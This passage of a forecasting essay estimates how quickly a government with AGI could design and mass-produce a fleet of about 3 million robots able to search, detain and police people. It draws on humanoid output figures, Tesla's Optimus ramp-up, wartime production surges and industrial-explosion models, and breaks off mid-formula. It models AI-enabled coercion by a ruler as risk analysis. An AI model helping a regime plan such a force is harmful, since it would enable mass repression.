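A robot army would have to be more reliable than factory robots because people would resist it and, unlike the objects a factory robot handles, could learn how to defeat it. If 3 million robots each dealt with ten people a day and 99.9 percent of those encounters went as intended, there would still be 30,000 failures a day. A regime might tolerate that number, but people would share what had worked, and others would copy it.

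Robots have faced hostile people, but almost always with humans operating them. In 2024 police in Massachusetts sent a remotely controlled quadruped into a house where an armed man was hiding. It found him, and he knocked it over and shot it. Police robots still did mostly patrol and support work in 2025 and 2026. Armies have gone further, using ground robots to carry supplies and wounded soldiers, clear mines and sometimes carry guns, according to the Stanford review. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots without any Ukrainian infantry taking part.

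That surrender may be the closest thing yet to an arrest by machine, but people were steering the machines, and the soldiers gave up because they expected to be killed otherwise. A robot that only has to threaten to kill people needs very little dexterity, so its D could be close to zero once AI can replace the operators. The robots in the fleet of 3 million must also be able to search and restrain people, which makes their D much longer.

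### From prototype to field

Ukrainian drone makers often change a drone's radio or software within weeks of soldiers reporting a new kind of jamming. They can move this fast because small drones are cheap, soldiers are in constant touch with the makers, and the makers can afford to lose a few drones in trials. However, these are changes to a machine that already works. If a robot enforcer needed 10 to 30 revisions of this kind, at three weeks each, D would be between seven months and a little under two years. Both the number of revisions and the time per revision are guesses.

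Most of the three weeks would go on finding out why something failed, making a new part and fitting it. Running the tests would take less time. To be 95 percent confident that a robot has a serious fault less than once in 1,000 hours, engineers need to see about 3,000 hours without one, and a hundred robots running 20 hours a day would log that in a day and a half. Testing for wear takes longer, since engineers need to know whether a knee joint lasts a year, but they can speed this up by overloading the joint.

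Official weapons programmes are far slower. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that major Pentagon programmes take almost 12 years on average to deliver even an initial capability. Many of these develop aircraft, ships or missiles, and the 12 years cover contracts, budget rounds and early production as well as design. A ruler with AGI and no legislature to answer to could skip much of that, so the figure is more useful as an upper limit than as an estimate.

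Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because they also have to cope with the public. Holson points out that Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, was on the road in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so eleven years is a fairer estimate. Part of that time was spent making the cars acceptably safe, which a coercive government might not bother to do.

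### A range for D

AGI would speed up thinking more than it would speed up building and testing. Let H be the number of years that human engineers would still have needed on the day AGI arrives, and p the share of that time taken up by physical work. If AI makes the thinking s times faster and the physical work m times faster, then

D = H × ((1 − p)/s + p/m)

Holson's lower estimate for home robots gives H = 6 years. If a third of that is physical work, AI does the thinking ten times faster, and extra robots working round the clock double the pace of testing, D is 1.4 years. Even if the thinking took no time, the physical work would take one year. The table varies these assumptions, all of which are rough.

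| Case | H (years) | p | s | m | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives when robots are nearly ready | 1 | 1/3 | 10 | 4 | 8 weeks |
| Holson's six years, faster testing | 6 | 1/3 | 10 | 2 | 1.4 years |
| Holson's six years, testing at human pace | 6 | 1/3 | 10 | 1 | 2.4 years |
| Touch needs long laboratory research | 15 | 0.6 | 10 | 1 | 9.6 years |

D could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a few weeks to ten years, with a central estimate of about 18 months and a most likely range of six months to four years. A few weeks would be enough if factories were already making robots with adequate bodies and hands, and AGI only had to supply the software. It might also be enough if superintelligence could get a design right with very few trials, which is roughly what Kokotajlo's guess requires. Ten years is plausible only if Brooks is right about touch and AI finds no way around the problem.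 That seems less likely than it did in 2025 because Physical Intelligence got through Holson's tests so quickly, though a 52 percent success rate is still far below what a robot police force would need.

D also depends on when AGI arrives, because human engineers keep working on robots in the meantime. If AGI came in 2027, most of Holson's six years would still lie ahead. If it came in 2036, Binder thinks millions of robots could already be at work, and D might be no more than the weeks needed to train them for a different job.

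## How much robot-making capacity would there be at the start?

A government with a working robot design still needs factories to build it. How soon production can start depends on factory latency, L, and its initial scale depends on starting output, P. P is easy to overestimate because the world makes about 50 million robots a year, but nearly all are vacuum cleaners and drones.

### What factories make now

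Epoch AI has estimated the 2025 output of five types of robot. The last column uses the same standard as the target fleet above, counting only ground robots that can carry out searches, detain people and hold a building.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Could it count toward the fleet? |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | Yes, once a working design exists |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | Partly, if they carry an arm |
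| Robotic arms | 570,000 | No, most stay in one place |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | No, most are robot vacuums |
| Drones | 16 million | No |

Factories made five times as many quadrupeds as humanoids, so quadrupeds look like the easiest place to start. Customers buy them for inspection, security and surveillance, which is close to police work. But the cheapest, which now cost about $1,600, probably can't carry an arm strong enough to open a heavy door. Companies that make robotic arms could be more useful than the arms themselves, because they already know how to mass-produce motorised joints.

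Simple machines such as drones can reach high production volumes quickly. After Russia invaded Ukraine, production of first-person-view drones (small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera) rose to over 2 million a year, according to Epoch AI. Production started in artisan workshops, without purpose-built factories. The eight million a year mentioned earlier for Ukraine is much higher, perhaps because some estimates count what the workshops could make rather than what they deliver. Humanoid makers can't start the same way because humanoids need proper production lines.

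### Humanoids in 2026

Humanoid robot output has grown a great deal since 2025, but counts for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The market researcher Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 robots worldwide and its counterpart Counterpoint just over 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). A second Chinese industry body, the Committee of 100, put China's shipments above 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

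In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 廖 (2026) warns against comparing the last figure with the 14,400 that an earlier report gave for China in all of 2025, because neither report includes its counting method.

Output from Unitree, one of the two largest makers, provides a rough check on the world total. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, according to its listing prospectus, which 廖 cites. By 12 August 2026 it had built about 18,000 in all, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). It can therefore have built at most 12,300 in the first seven and a half months of 2026. ChinaTechNews puts the combined market share of Unitree and its rival AgiBot at about three-quarters. If the world total for the half-year was 41,000, AgiBot would have had to ship more than 18,000 robots, about 50% more than the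 most Unitree could have made. If the total was 22,000, AgiBot would have had to ship only about 4,000.

The lower counts therefore seem more accurate for two-legged robots. The higher counts may include robots with a human-like torso on wheels, which Unitree excludes from its own total. Doubling the half-year figures gives a world rate of 38,000 to 82,000 humanoids a year in mid-2026.

### Targets are much larger than deliveries

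The factory capacity that companies announce is far higher than their output. UBTech, another Chinese maker, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025. By the end of that year it had the capacity to make more than 6,000 a year.

The gap between planned capacity and actual output is widest at the American carmaker Tesla, which makes a humanoid called Optimus. Tesla designed its first Optimus line, in Fremont, California, for a million robots a year. The target for a second plant, in Texas, is 10 million a year, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of a call with investors. Fremont's output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the spring to several hundred a week in August, according to a report by The Information cited in Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026). If "several hundred" means 400, that is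 about 20,000 a year, or 2% of what the line was designed for. Managers hoped to have a line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026, and eventually 20,000 a week.

In October Tesla announced the first Optimus robots to meet its standard for mass production. It still didn't say in its results how many it had made, and it left the entry for Optimus capacity blank (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, told investors that reaching 20,000 a week would take at least another year. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the part in shortest supply limits how fast Tesla can build the robots. The hands are the hardest to make.

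Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that customers could get their first robots in 2027. Musk expects this around the end of that year and has told investors not to count on large sales before then. In early December he said Tesla would probably reach large-scale production in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*. Taking P from Tesla's design capacity would give a value about 50 times the August output.

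### Most humanoids sold today do no useful work

Even the number of robots delivered is a poor guide to P, because P counts only usable robots. Epoch AI points out that most of today's humanoids can't do much real work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. For example, a robot that a university buys to study walking is included in shipment figures even though it adds nothing to a police force.

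Most of Tesla's robots stay within the company. Lambert reports that Tesla uses most of them for testing, training and collecting data. Those in its factories work in supervised areas on tasks that engineers have programmed individually. The version Tesla plans to sell has to meet stricter durability standards than the current one. The company intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise. That may be a sensible way to get a working design sooner, but it shortens D without changing P.

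Usable output today is zero by the standard of the target fleet, because no humanoid can reliably search and restrain people. P depends on how much existing capacity could switch to a working design once there was one. If the design needed only better software, every suitable line could switch at once, and a government could also seize the robots already in laboratories and showrooms. Those robots would add little, because fewer than 60,000 humanoids were shipped in 2025 and the first half of 2026, even on the highest count. If the design needed stronger hands or a heavier body, much of the existing equipment would be of little use, and P would depend on new or refitted lines.

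### China's head start

Chinese makers shipped more than 97 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The Committee of 100 gives the same share. China also leads in quadrupeds, where Unitree alone has about 40 percent of the world market.

If China's share of shipments is 97 percent, it ships 32 times as many humanoids as the rest of the world combined. The rest of the world would be five doublings behind, or five years if output doubled once a year. That overstates the gap with the United States, because shipments leave out robots that makers keep for their own use. By the Committee of 100's figures, all countries other than China together shipped about 1,200 humanoids in six months. Tesla would build that many in three weeks at 400 a week. The United States was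 probably only one or two doublings behind China in output in the late summer of 2026.

Countries without their own humanoid maker would start much later because they would have to build the factories first, and the parts would still come mostly from abroad. China has suppliers for nearly everything in a humanoid, from chips and components to complete machines, many of them in the same industrial clusters as the companies they supply. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that even Tesla is tempted to use Chinese suppliers for mass production. A government could buy finished robots from China, but its police force would then depend on a foreign power for spare parts and software updates. China could also stop selling as soon as it wanted the robots for itself.

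### How long does a factory take?

Installing and calibrating precision equipment, developing the production process and training staff are usually harder than putting up the factory building. Epoch AI thinks opening a new factory in China would take six to nine months if money were not a constraint, compared with the usual ten to twelve. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Refitting an existing car plant in the United States takes six to ten months, which removes most of the disadvantage for a country that already has car plants. China has less reason to refit because it can build a new factory just as quickly.

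| Project | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Shanghai, new | 8 months | Breaking ground to trial production of cars |
| Ford Louisville, refit | 8 to 10 months | Petrol cars to electric cars |
| Tesla Fremont, refit | 7 to 9 months | Announcement to first Optimus output |
| Tesla Texas, new | 6 months so far | Cleared site to most of the steel frame |

The Fremont project is the best evidence yet on L, because it turned a car line into a humanoid line. Tesla announced the conversion on 28 January 2026, according to MarketBeat (2026), and stopped making its Model S and Model X cars there in early May. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes workers removing the old lines and installing the first Optimus equipment. The plant was making several hundred robots a week by August, about seven months after the announcement, and Tesla declared the start of production in October,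 nearly nine months after the announcement. Tesla presumably decided on the conversion before announcing it, so the true latency was probably a little longer.

Tesla's new plant in Texas is progressing more slowly than its Shanghai plant did. Zhou reports that the Texas site was bare ground at the end of March 2026 and that most of the steel frame was up by September. Tesla still had concrete to pour in Texas at that stage, whereas in Shanghai it was two months from trial production.

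Fremont's first robots came seven to nine months after the announcement, but large-scale production won't come until almost two years after it, if Musk's latest date holds. L covers only the wait for the first robots, and the later rise in output is part of the build-up. Setting L at nine months and P at a million would therefore have Fremont running at full capacity a year before Tesla expects it to.

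AGI could shorten some of these steps by planning a factory's layout in hours and helping engineers work out why a new line keeps stopping. A determined government could also waive the permit requirements that slow down Western building. Steel frames and machine tools would still take time to make and install. Epoch AI's times don't account for any of this help. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the whole scale-up two to ten times faster than anything in the past.

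### Ten million humanoids a year

Epoch AI works out what it would take to make 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times the 2025 output. It starts from RoboFab, a factory in the United States that belongs to the robot maker Agility. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet and has a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Epoch supposes that it could really manage 60 percent of that:

6,000 robots ÷ 70,000 square feet ≈ 0.09 robots per square foot per year

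Dividing 10 million by 0.09 gives about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's car factory in Texas. Each plant takes about 2,000 people to build, so all 20 would need 40,000. Epoch then uses two other industries to estimate how many people would run the plants. Battery factories take about as many people to run as to build, which would mean another 40,000. Car plants take two to three times as many to run as to build, which would mean 80,000 to 120,000. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, so the companies could train people during construction.

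None of this is large for a big industrial country. But the calculation assumes a production target that RoboFab is far from meeting. RoboFab makes between 150 and 500 robots a year, and at that density, making 10 million a year would take at least 1.4 billion square feet, 13 times Epoch's figure. Its output is probably low more because it lacks orders than because it lacks space. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, which suggests that Epoch's density is achievable.

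The staffing estimate is less reliable. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab. With as many workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000 workers, over six times the top of Epoch's range. Epoch expects economies of scale to reduce this number, and they surely would to some extent. Even needing 800,000 workers would not stop a government willing to draft them, though training that many would take longer.

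At the same density, a government that wanted to build an army of 3 million humanoids in a single year would need about 33 million square feet of factory space, or six plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. Ford's Louisville plant, at 3 million square feet, could make about 270,000 a year after a refit. These figures cover only final assembly. The factories that make the motors, gearboxes and sensors would have to expand as well.

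### Could car factories make a billion robots?

The most ambitious estimate of what existing industry could do dates from January 2025. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, asks how many robots the world's car factories could make if they stopped making cars. He measures their capacity by the weight of what they produce. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at about 1,500 kg each. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, and Todd assumes that half the capacity would be lost in conversion:

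90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion robots a year and thinks converted car factories might reach it in under five years, since car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. The companies would have a strong reason to convert, because billions of people do physical work and Todd expects that a capable humanoid would eventually cost less than a dollar an hour to run. If car factories were unsuitable, he thinks the scale-up would take much longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or about 17 years at one doubling a year.

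Weight is a crude measure of how hard something is to make, as readers of the estimate pointed out. A humanoid has more motors and joints than a car, so each kilogram needs more machining and assembly. One reader suggested doubling the processing required per kilogram. Todd agreed that he should have included a factor of two, but said he was only trying to get within a factor of ten, and that some robots would be lighter or simpler than a humanoid.

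People would also still want cars, and making fewer would raise their price, giving some factories a reason not to convert. Todd replied that if only half the factories converted, they could still make half a billion robots a year. Applying both corrections to the unrounded figure leaves about 210 million a year.

A reader objected that Todd's estimate left out the cost of servicing the robots. Todd replied that he had assumed each robot would last only three years and wouldn't need much upkeep. Someone responded that a car driven 20 hours a day for three years would cover about a million miles and might go through two engines and three transmissions. Todd accepted that his hardware costs could be too low by a factor of two, and his article now allows a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, which roughly doubles the hardware cost. For a robot army, the supply of parts matters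 more than the money. Spare motors and joints come from the same suppliers as new ones, so frequent breakdowns would leave fewer parts for building new robots.

The lithium needed to make a billion robots a year looks much lower than ten times current world production, the figure in an objection Todd relayed. By Todd's figures, Optimus draws about 0.3 kilowatts, so it would need a 1.2 kilowatt-hour battery to work for four hours. A billion of these batteries would hold 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours, and Epoch AI puts current world battery production at 2 billion a year. Lithium would still be a serious constraint at a billion robots a year, especially if people still wanted electric cars, but 3 million robots would use about 0.2 percent of current battery production.

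It is harder to say how much of a car factory could be used to make robots. Kokotajlo thought cars and humanoid robots were fairly similar, since both use batteries, chips, electric motors and sensors, and cars also need giant casting presses that humanoids don't. He mentioned Tesla as a company already switching from one to the other. Tesla's experience since then only partly supports his view. In a call with investors transcribed by AllMind, Musk says that Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled up, because every part of it is new. Carmakers can order wheels and windscreens from existing suppliers, but "with Optimus, there is no supply chain", so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself.

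Estimating capacity from floor space gives a much lower figure than estimating it from weight. Epoch AI's densities are 0.1 cars and 0.09 humanoids per square foot, so a converted plant would make about nine robots for every ten cars it used to make, and all the car factories in the world could make about 80 million robots a year. Todd's figure requires more than nine robots for every car. Tesla's Fremont plant might eventually show which estimate is closer. Tesla built fewer than 51,000 Model S and Model X cars there in the year before the refit, so its target of a million robots comes to about 20 per car, though it is so far making fewer than one per car.

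The dispute matters a great deal for forecasts of physical labour, but much less for forecasts of coercion. Even on the floor-space figure, 4 percent of the world's car-making capacity could produce 3 million humanoids a year if suppliers kept up.

### Ranges for P and L

If AGI arrives in the next few years, a reasonable range for P is 50,000 to 1 million usable robots a year, with 200,000 as a central estimate. The low end is roughly the rate Tesla hopes to reach by the end of 2026, and is near the bottom of the range for world humanoid output in mid-2026. It would fit a country that started with one maker, or a design that only some existing lines could produce. The central estimate is about the rate Epoch AI expects worldwide at the end of 2027 if growth slows somewhat. One refitted plant the size of Ford's Louisville plant could also reach that rate, though not in its first months.

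Making a million robots a year would take about four such plants running at full rate from the first day of the build-up, or Fremont working as designed. It would also take about twice as many precision gearboxes for humanoids as the world's suppliers can now provide. Kokotajlo's superintelligence settings start at a million a year, which is optimistic for AGI alone. If AGI came in the mid-2030s instead, ordinary commercial growth might already have taken output past a million, and the upper limit would no longer apply.

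A reasonable range for L is six months to two years, with nine months as the central estimate. Epoch AI thinks six months is the fastest possible time for building a new factory in China or refitting an American one, and Kokotajlo also allowed a superintelligence six months. Tesla needed about nine months at Fremont. The two-year figure is for a Western country that has to build from nothing, and a country with little manufacturing experience could take longer.

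L could also be close to zero for lines that already make a suitable robot and need only new software. A government with such lines could start at once, but P would be no higher than their current output until the refitted plants opened.

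## How fast could robot output double?

Once the first factories are running, the wait depends mainly on the doubling time, T. In the 5.3-year example, raising T from one year to two would add 21 months, while halving the starting output would add 11.

Nobody can measure the doubling time, T, for a robot that does police work, because no such robot exists. Forecasters instead use production records from factories run by people and calculations about an economy in which robots have replaced the workers. Most of the calculations describe the whole economy, which may double much more slowly than robot output.

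### Growth with people running the factories

Epoch AI estimates that yearly output of humanoids doubled every 6 months between 2022 and 2025. Output of quadrupeds doubled every 10 months, drones every 33, wheeled robots every 42 and robotic arms every 98, or about eight years.

Epoch thinks the humanoid trend, which would reach about 75 million robots a year by 2031 if it continued, is probably an anomaly. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and the laboratories and marketing departments that buy most humanoids today won't want millions. But the lower counts for the first half of 2026, which seem more accurate, come to an annual rate of roughly 40,000 humanoids. That is 2.5 times the 2025 figure, and the midpoints of the two periods are nine months apart, so output was still doubling about every seven months.

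The quadruped trend is better evidence because customers buy these robots to do a job and makers already produce far more of them. Demand grew partly because Chinese makers charged over 90 percent less than the American company Boston Dynamics.

The eight-year figure for robotic arms is a poor guide to how fast factories could make them, because slow growth in a mature product mostly reflects demand. Carmakers and electronics companies have bought arms for decades and usually want only a few more each year. When China's factories expanded in the 2010s, sales of arms grew rapidly again after a long plateau. It is more useful to ask what happens when customers suddenly want far more arms.

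### What a demand shock does

A robot that could do most manual work would sell as fast as anyone could make it, and a ruler who wanted an army might pay almost any price. Epoch therefore looked at products that had a demand shock caused by war. The table gives yearly growth before and after each shock, and the doubling time implied by the later growth.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
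|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x | 4.65x | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0x | 1.7x | 16 months |

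In the cases Epoch considers most comparable, the shock multiplied yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped output now grows about 2.3-fold a year. The same multipliers would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, so output would double every five to seven months. Epoch's own range is five to eight months. For arms, wheeled robots and drones, it infers doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

This method assumes that a shock speeds up a fast-growing product by the same factor as a slow-growing one, which is doubtful. Humanoid output grew fourfold a year from 2022 to 2025. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 would mean growth of 5.6-fold to 8.8-fold a year, faster than anything in the table. Epoch avoids the problem by assuming that humanoid growth slows to one doubling every nine months before the shock. Kokotajlo's human-only guess of tenfold growth a year exceeds every case in the table, including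 the fighter aircraft, by even more.

The wartime cases could overstate or understate how fast robot output would grow. Governments redirected whole economies and converted car factories to make weapons, which ordinary robot companies can't do but a ruler might. But robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so companies would have a stronger reason to clear every obstacle. Money alone doesn't remove the obstacles quickly. Even with huge government spending, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

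Epoch also made a separate estimate based on how fast factories and parts suppliers could expand. It assumes that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when the world might be making 200,000 humanoids a year. It considers 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if makers of precision gearboxes expand aggressively. Over those three years, output in the lower range would double every 9 to 12 months. But building factories takes up much of the first year, and the lag formula already counts that wait as L. Over the remaining two years, output would double every six to eight months in the lower range and every four to five months in the higher one.

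### Why companies with working robots still grow slowly

Some robots already work well, but the companies that run them have still taken years to expand. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how much this matters. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Lee is a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. They were discussing when AI could maintain and expand itself if every human died, which would take many more machines than a robot army. Cotra thinks AI will probably be able to do this within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

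Six years before the debate, Lee went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He isn't sure why, though he suspects thin profit margins and the labour needed to maintain the robots. Waymo also has working technology, but it still needs years to get enough cars and permits. From these examples, Lee guesses that going from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years.

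Lee's guess is less pessimistic about doubling time than it sounds. Starting from 200,000 robots a year, output would have to double about every 15 months to make 100 million robots in ten years, or about every 35 months to make them in twenty. At those rates, a fleet of 3 million would be ready in roughly four to six years. Lee also counts from a prototype, before any factory exists, so he may have even shorter doubling times in mind.

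Cotra replied that poor software probably holds humanoids back more than poor bodies, as it did with self-driving cars. Companies already make thousands of humanoids a year, so there may be plenty of bodies available when the software is good enough. She then asked Lee to suppose that everyone agreed the bodies were good enough, and that output went from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000 in successive years. In that case, she suggested, forecasters should extend the trend, as they would for solar panels or batteries. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is very predictable once it has started. But he thought repairs would still be a problem, since nobody can make money from a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week.

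Cotra's argument about growth is stronger for a robot army, because neither thin profit margins nor permits would stop a ruler who paid for the robots with taxes. Repairs would still matter. If robots lasted a week and nobody could repair them, keeping 3 million in service would take 156 million new ones a year.

### When robots build robots

People could run the factories throughout the build-up of a fleet of 3 million robots. But a robot that can search a flat can probably also do a good deal of factory work, and once robots replace the workers, factories can expand without hiring anyone. In *The industrial explosion* (May 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated how fast the world's stock of robots and other machines would then double. They assumed today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour as good as the best human experts, but no better.

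They began with what factories produce compared with what factories cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The essay prints billions, evidently by mistake.) If everything they made were buildings and equipment, they could produce a second set in

$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

This assumes that the new factories produce nothing in the meantime. If they started producing at once, growth would compound and output would double in about 1.4 years, although replacing worn-out machines would slow the doubling.

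Davidson and Hadshar start with a doubling time of two years and adjust it to a year or less. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which slows growth. The initial calculation also leaves out labour, which makes up roughly half the cost of the machines, but they think running factories day and night would more than compensate. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

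They also estimated how long a humanoid would take to earn its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and they assume it would get twice as much done in each hour. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months:

$100,000 ÷ ($40,000 × 3 × 2) ≈ 0.42 years

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short. The price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the number of factories would have to double too, and the maker would have to recover their cost ten times as fast. Building factories in weeks would cost even more, if it were possible at all. These extra costs become small at a doubling time of about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen their estimate to between one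 and two years. They then halve it, to about a year or less, because they assume that half the cost of a robot is for human thinking that AI could do almost for free.

The two methods agree only after large, rough adjustments. The payback method also values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful. Davidson and Hadshar give the payback method less weight for other reasons. The factory comparison is the better guide because a robot economy would have to reproduce machines and buildings.

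The essay also gives two different estimates. The main text puts the initial doubling time at about a year, "rather than a month or a decade". An appendix gets the same result, but then notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years and concludes that the doubling time is probably "a few years". If it is three years instead of one, building a fleet of 3 million takes three years longer.

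*The industrial explosion* assumes that people reinvest everything the robots produce, as one of its authors acknowledged in a comment. Today people reinvest about 20 percent of output. At that rate, each doubling would take five times as long. A ruler who sends robots to police a city would also slow the doubling, though by less, because those robots aren't building anything.

### Would later doublings be faster?

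Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. If robots and the machines that make them become twice as easy to produce, their numbers can grow twice as fast. How soon this happens depends on how many times production must double before the cost halves. Davidson and Hadshar collected figures of one to 2.5 doublings for hardware, one to ten for chemicals and about three for the economy as a whole. Computer chips, a well-known exception, needed only 0.2. For robots, the investment firm ARK Invest estimates one doubling but has not published its data, while Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to five.

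Learning at these rates would only moderately shorten the time needed to build a robot army. Suppose the doubling time, T, starts at one year and halves with every three doublings of output. Starting from 200,000 robots a year, building a fleet of 3 million would take 2.8 years, compared with 3.5 if T stayed constant. If T halved with every five doublings, it would take 3.1 years. If T halved with every doubling, output would become infinite after about 17 months, so learning that fast could not last long.

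The same arithmetic is a problem for Kokotajlo's 18-day doubling time. Getting from one year to 18 days means halving the doubling time more than four times. If each halving takes three doublings of output, output would first have to double 13 times, from 200,000 robots a year to 1.6 billion. Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling times of days or weeks eventually, partly because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But on their account, doubling times would become that short only after a huge expansion, long after there were enough robots for an army.

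A commenter on *The industrial explosion* argued that a superintelligence would need fewer doublings than human engineers to halve the cost, because it could learn more from each experiment. A co-author replied that this would be a one-time gain. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from every robot built, it might reach a one-month doubling time with 10 billion robots where humans would have needed 100 billion. After that, it would improve at the usual rate per doubling.

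The commenter wasn't convinced and argued that the advantage of intelligence can become enormous. Modern engineers can build a rope bridge that holds on the first try, he said, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. The author answered that this could happen if humans reached the limit of what they could design and the superintelligence kept going. The author eventually allowed that superintelligence might permanently learn faster, but neither had data to settle the question.

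Even a single tenfold jump in learning would equal 3.3 extra doublings of experience. If cost halves with every three doublings, that would cut a one-year doubling time to between five and six months.

### Binder's calculation for the whole economy

Binder makes the factory comparison more carefully. A ratio for all of manufacturing leaves out the mines, power stations and building firms that factories depend on. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) includes them by using the 2017 US input-output tables, which cover 398 industries. Economists have long trusted such tables. Their inventor, Wassily Leontief, used them in 1945 to project US steel needs in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

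The calculation requires three facts about each industry: what it uses up to make a dollar of output, how much equipment and building it needs, and how fast these wear out. If people consume nothing, then for every product

output = amount used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital needed

Binder solves this for all industries at once to find the mix that can grow fastest. The growth rate of that mix is the maximum self-reproduction rate.

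An economy with only one product shows how the method works. Suppose that making a dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 5 cents of machinery, which leaves 45 cents for new machinery. If a dollar of yearly output needs 75 cents of machinery, the economy can grow at a rate of 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6 a year. It then doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.6 years, or about 14 months.

Binder starts with free labour and then adds costs and delays one at a time. In the table, "emergency hours" means factories work around the clock but stop for maintenance, and "every hour" means they never stop. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two.

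| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, emergency hours | Doubling time, every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| Part of output goes to consumers | 26 months | 15 months |

Robots and computing have little effect on the doubling time because they are a small part of what the economy has to build. Consumption matters most, and in his August 2026 article Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would also grow more slowly, with a doubling time closer to two years than one, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants take more capital to build.

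Lee's objection about repairs and awkward jobs applies here too, since the model assumes that machines do everything. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could take it on, and output could grow 20-fold before there were too few people. In the 5.3-year example, robot output grows only about 11-fold before the fleet reaches 3 million. Lee might answer that the available people would often be in the wrong place, because a mine in Chile that needs a human to fix a machine needs that person on site.

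These figures are based on today's production methods, which companies chose because human workers are expensive. Binder has also calculated what would happen if those methods changed but engineers invented nothing new. Robot factories wouldn't need offices, canteens or payroll departments. AI could run the average plant more like the best ones. Factories could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because the economy would grow so fast that a machine built to last 30 years would add little to total output for most of its life.

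Some older production methods would be better because they use less machinery, which matters more when robots make labour cheap. A steel mill in 1947, for example, needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each ton of steel. When Binder combined methods from five years, the earliest being 1947, his central estimate for the economy's doubling time fell to between four and eight months.

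He is most confident about the gain from removing the offices and services that only humans need. Assuming construction delays are as short as AGI might make them, that change alone cuts the doubling time from about 12 months to nine and a half. Most of the remaining estimated gain depends on rough guesses about how much cheaper engineers could make equipment and how well they could combine old methods with new ones.

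Building time becomes a serious obstacle at these speeds. If machines make *a* times their own value each year, and there is an average delay of *d* years before new machines start work, the growth rate *g* satisfies

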